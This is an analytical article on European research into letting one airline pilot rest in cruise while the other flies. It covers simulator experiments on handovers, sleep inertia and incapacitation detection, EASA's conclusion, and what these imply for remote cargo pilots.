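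Surprisingly, the captains thought they understood the situation better than the pilots who had been there all along. The A350's displays probably helped, because they list each failure and its consequences. But people can also feel well informed because they don't know what they have missed. One captain missed the notice about Lisbon airport and first chose to land there, and later rated his own performance ten out of ten.

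Rutten and colleagues warn that nine crews are too few for statistical claims and present the experiment only as a way to find possible problems. No crew faced the same events with both pilots in their seats from the start, so the ratings don't show how much harder it was to be alone.

### When to wake the captain

The hydraulic failure met a written condition for ending the rest period, and all nine pilots called the captain back. With the sick passenger, they had to use their own judgement. Four called after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the last message, by which time they already knew they had to land.

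Calling the resting captain early mostly made the work easier, because two people could plan the diversion. But some pilots were reluctant to wake a captain for a passenger who might recover. They feared the pressure not to call would be worse on a real flight, especially if airlines used the rest periods to keep two pilots on duty for longer than the rules now allow. Interrupting the captain's sleep might then leave the crew without enough permitted working time to reach the destination.

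The flying pilot also had to decide whether to change course alone. Rutten and colleagues report six such decisions in the 18 flights in one passage and eight in another. One pilot headed for Lisbon after overlooking that the airport had closed, and noticed the mistake only while explaining the plan to the captain. Correcting it took a few minutes in the simulator, but the mistake would have been more serious if the crew had discovered it on the approach.

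Waiting for the captain was also risky. After the double hydraulic failure, a red message to land as soon as possible appeared, but one pilot kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain until the captain could take part.

### Explaining a failure while dealing with it

In a planned handover, the flying pilot can choose a quiet moment to explain what has happened. When something goes wrong, the captain needs that explanation more, but the flying pilot has less time to give it.

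One crew that kept to the 15-minute rule shows how this worked during the hydraulic failure.

| Time since the rest period began | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | The first hydraulic system overheats |
| 10:12 | The flying pilot calls the captain |
| 13:51 | The captain sits down, and the second system begins to fail |
| 23:03 | The crew declares an emergency |
| 24:51 | The pilots hold their briefing and the captain resumes duty |

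The captain sat in the next seat for 11 minutes without being allowed to do anything. Meanwhile, the flying pilot had to work through the checklists, talk to air traffic control and start choosing an airport. He rated his mental effort at 10, and his awareness score before the captain could help was 15, the lowest of any flying pilot.

If he had stopped to brief the captain fully at 13:51, he would have had to delay dealing with the second failure. But because he left the full briefing until later, he had no second opinion when he most needed one.

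In 11 of the 18 flights, the captain broke the rule and began helping early, twice within about three minutes of the call. After the hydraulic failure, the three flying pilots whose captains followed the rule all rated their mental effort at 8 or more, while the other six had a median rating of 6.5. This is consistent with early help reducing the load, but nine ratings are too few to establish it.

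The captains who broke the rule were wide awake, so they had good reason to break it. A captain woken from deep sleep might feel just as ready and be wrong, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly. Rutten and colleagues therefore expect many pilots to ignore a fixed waiting time in an emergency. They want clear guidance on what a newly woken pilot may safely do, which seems more realistic than forbidding everything for 15 minutes.

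Good displays can shorten the briefing. During the hydraulic failure, captains could see the state of the aircraft for themselves, but not what their colleague had already tried. The displays were much less useful when a passenger was sick, because the flying pilot had the doctor's advice and the news of Lisbon's closure only in memory or on paper. An automatic summary of messages and actions would help in both cases. Explaining a decision aloud before acting on it would also help, since that is how the pilot heading for Lisbon found his mistake.

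### Pilots who really slept

In the second experiment, the resting pilots did sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe the tests, held in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. They had planned to test ten crews twice each, but after ten months they had recruited only five, and tested each once.

The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. At half past six, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, while the captain flew.

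In two crews, the first officer's rest period lasted the full 150 minutes. These first officers slept for 99 minutes on average and had been awake for about an hour when an engine caught fire. In the other three crews, the captain woke the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and the fire began three minutes later. The two first officers in this group with usable recordings had slept for 38 minutes on average.

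| Average time from the start of the fire | First officer awake for about an hour | First officer awake for about four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

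The researchers found no effect of sleep inertia on the urgent steps. Clearing the warning, which they did not consider urgent, took longer, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes.

This is weak evidence that waking up is harmless. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes and that it affects accuracy more than speed. The woken pilots whose sleep was recorded had been in light sleep, and someone woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably do worse. The times were also measured for the whole crew, so an alert captain could have made up for a slow first officer. One of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act at all, and his captain did both jobs.

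At 900 km/h, the aircraft would travel 525 km if a pilot needed 35 minutes to recover, compared with 225 km in the 15 minutes that the A350 experiment allowed. Over an ocean, that difference could considerably affect which airports were within reach.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had fallen asleep for a moment. In the two full-length tests, both captains said they were bored. The captains had little to do, and some avoided moving about or calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague.

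They had started the day short of sleep and could not have coffee or food during the test, so being alone was not the only cause. There was also no comparison flight with two pilots awake. Even so, one participant pointed out that in an emergency, the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who has just woken up. The benefits of the sleep were also uncertain, since only one of the two first officers who had the full rest period was clearly less tired than the captain afterwards.

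### What a second pilot notices

A pilot in the next seat notices when a colleague falls ill or makes a mistake. European pilots reported in a survey that they recognised subtle incapacitation, in which a colleague is impaired but has not collapsed, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, assume that this figure includes severe tiredness.

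In American accident records from the 1980s, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 recorded cases. A sleeping second pilot would be much better than none, provided something woke them in time.

In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. EASA's researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a person can. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and poor light may interfere. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a problem would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights usually have no flight attendants.

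The second pilot also checks the first one's work. For example, a pilot may repeat a controller's instruction correctly over the radio but then enter the wrong heading into the autopilot. A colleague who heard the instruction can catch the mistake, which a pilot checking alone may repeat. In the A350 experiment, one pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because another warning came on. Software could check some actions, such as which engine to shut down, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that would replace a second pilot's checks in general.

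A sudden loss of cabin pressure would endanger both pilots. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The researchers doubted whether the resting pilot could wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits to the toilet, but the rest period could last two and a half hours. The pilot at the controls can't leave, and if the need becomes urgent, the sleeping colleague may have to take over before being fully awake.

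### Unproven is different from unsafe

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This leaves open how dangerous the practice would be.

The experiments could not have settled the matter either way. Even if all nine A350 crews had coped perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence. The mistakes that did occur also can't be compared with those of two-pilot crews. For instance, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which made nearby runways seem too short and pointed them to London, about an hour further away. They may have left it out deliberately, and crews with two pilots at the controls might have done the same.

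The manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of the equipment being developed. Rutten and colleagues could say that a monitoring system would have to match a human colleague, but could not assess whether Airbus's system would. Much of their analysis therefore describes what a future aircraft would need.

Although the evidence is thin, the study identifies two safety losses when one pilot flies alone without new equipment. No second pilot checks the flying pilot's work, and it takes longer for anyone to notice if that pilot falls ill. Nobody has shown that anything makes up for these losses.

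Better sleep might be one compensation. Pilots who have rested during the cruise could be more alert for the landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground and they have little time to correct a mistake. EASA's definition refers to the *overall* level of safety, which would allow a gain in one part of the flight to offset a loss in another. The study examined situations one at a time and could not establish whether pilots would be better rested. An applicant making this argument would have to measure the effect over whole flights.

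### The dispute over the second pilot

Airbus has presented the plan as a way for pilots to organise their cockpit time better during the cruise. Its stated design aims include detecting drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping the pilot deal with failures, and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match the problems the researchers found fairly well, but Airbus has not shown publicly how it would achieve them.

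The pilots' associations see the plan as a way to save money. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper submitted to the ICAO assembly in August 2025, the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that automation should support two pilots and never replace one. They add that junior pilots learn by working beside experienced ones, and would do this less if one pilot slept while the other flew.

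The savings depend on the limits on pilots' working hours. If two pilots could stay on duty longer because they had slept in turn, an airline might not need a third on some long flights. Rutten and colleagues assumed the limits would stay as they are, so they expected no economic benefit. Raising the limits would save money but also create pressure not to wake a sleeping captain.

The federations have the stronger case for now, because the manufacturers must show that their plan is safe. But they go too far when they treat the study as confirming that the risks are intolerable. The pilots' federation itself described the outcome as "not a final verdict" in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

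In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on the rules from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The manufacturers had hoped for flights as early as 2027 or 2028. After the study ended, EASA said it would first concentrate on "smart cockpit" equipment in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls. This order is sensible because airlines can find out how often a drowsiness alarm misses a tired pilot while another pilot is there to notice.

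### How much of this applies to a remote pilot?

A remote pilot who starts a shift properly rested has no sleep inertia, and a loss of cabin pressure cannot affect someone on the ground. If the pilot falls ill, a colleague in the same room might notice quickly. Toilet breaks are easier to arrange if another qualified pilot is on duty.

The concern about boredom applies much more directly to cargo aircraft. The companion study of flights with only one pilot on board considered having an operator on the ground monitor one or more aircraft and help the pilot when something unusual happened. Rutten and colleagues concluded that researchers do not yet understand well enough how boredom and sudden increases in workload would affect this operator. Their other main concern was the security and reliability of the data link. A remote pilot of a cargo aircraft would face both problems.

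Handovers also remain a problem, because even a standby pilot who is awake and two metres away has to learn what has failed and what the first pilot has tried. The A350 captains had excellent displays and many years of experience, but some still missed important information. An airline that relies on a standby pilot should therefore have its crews practise mid-emergency handovers that include information not shown on the screen.

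If a remote pilot collapsed, the aircraft could follow its lost-link plan. A confused pilot with a working link would be harder to deal with, because the aircraft might carry out mistaken commands. Its computers would have to detect dangerous commands, or someone else would have to be able to take control from the pilot.

Europe's study compared a lone pilot with two, but the remote pilot of a Caravan would often replace only one. A remote pilot no better at the job than a lone airline pilot could therefore pass a test of equivalent safety that the airline pilot would fail. On a cargo airliner that now flies with two pilots, the remote system would have to be as safe as both pilots together.
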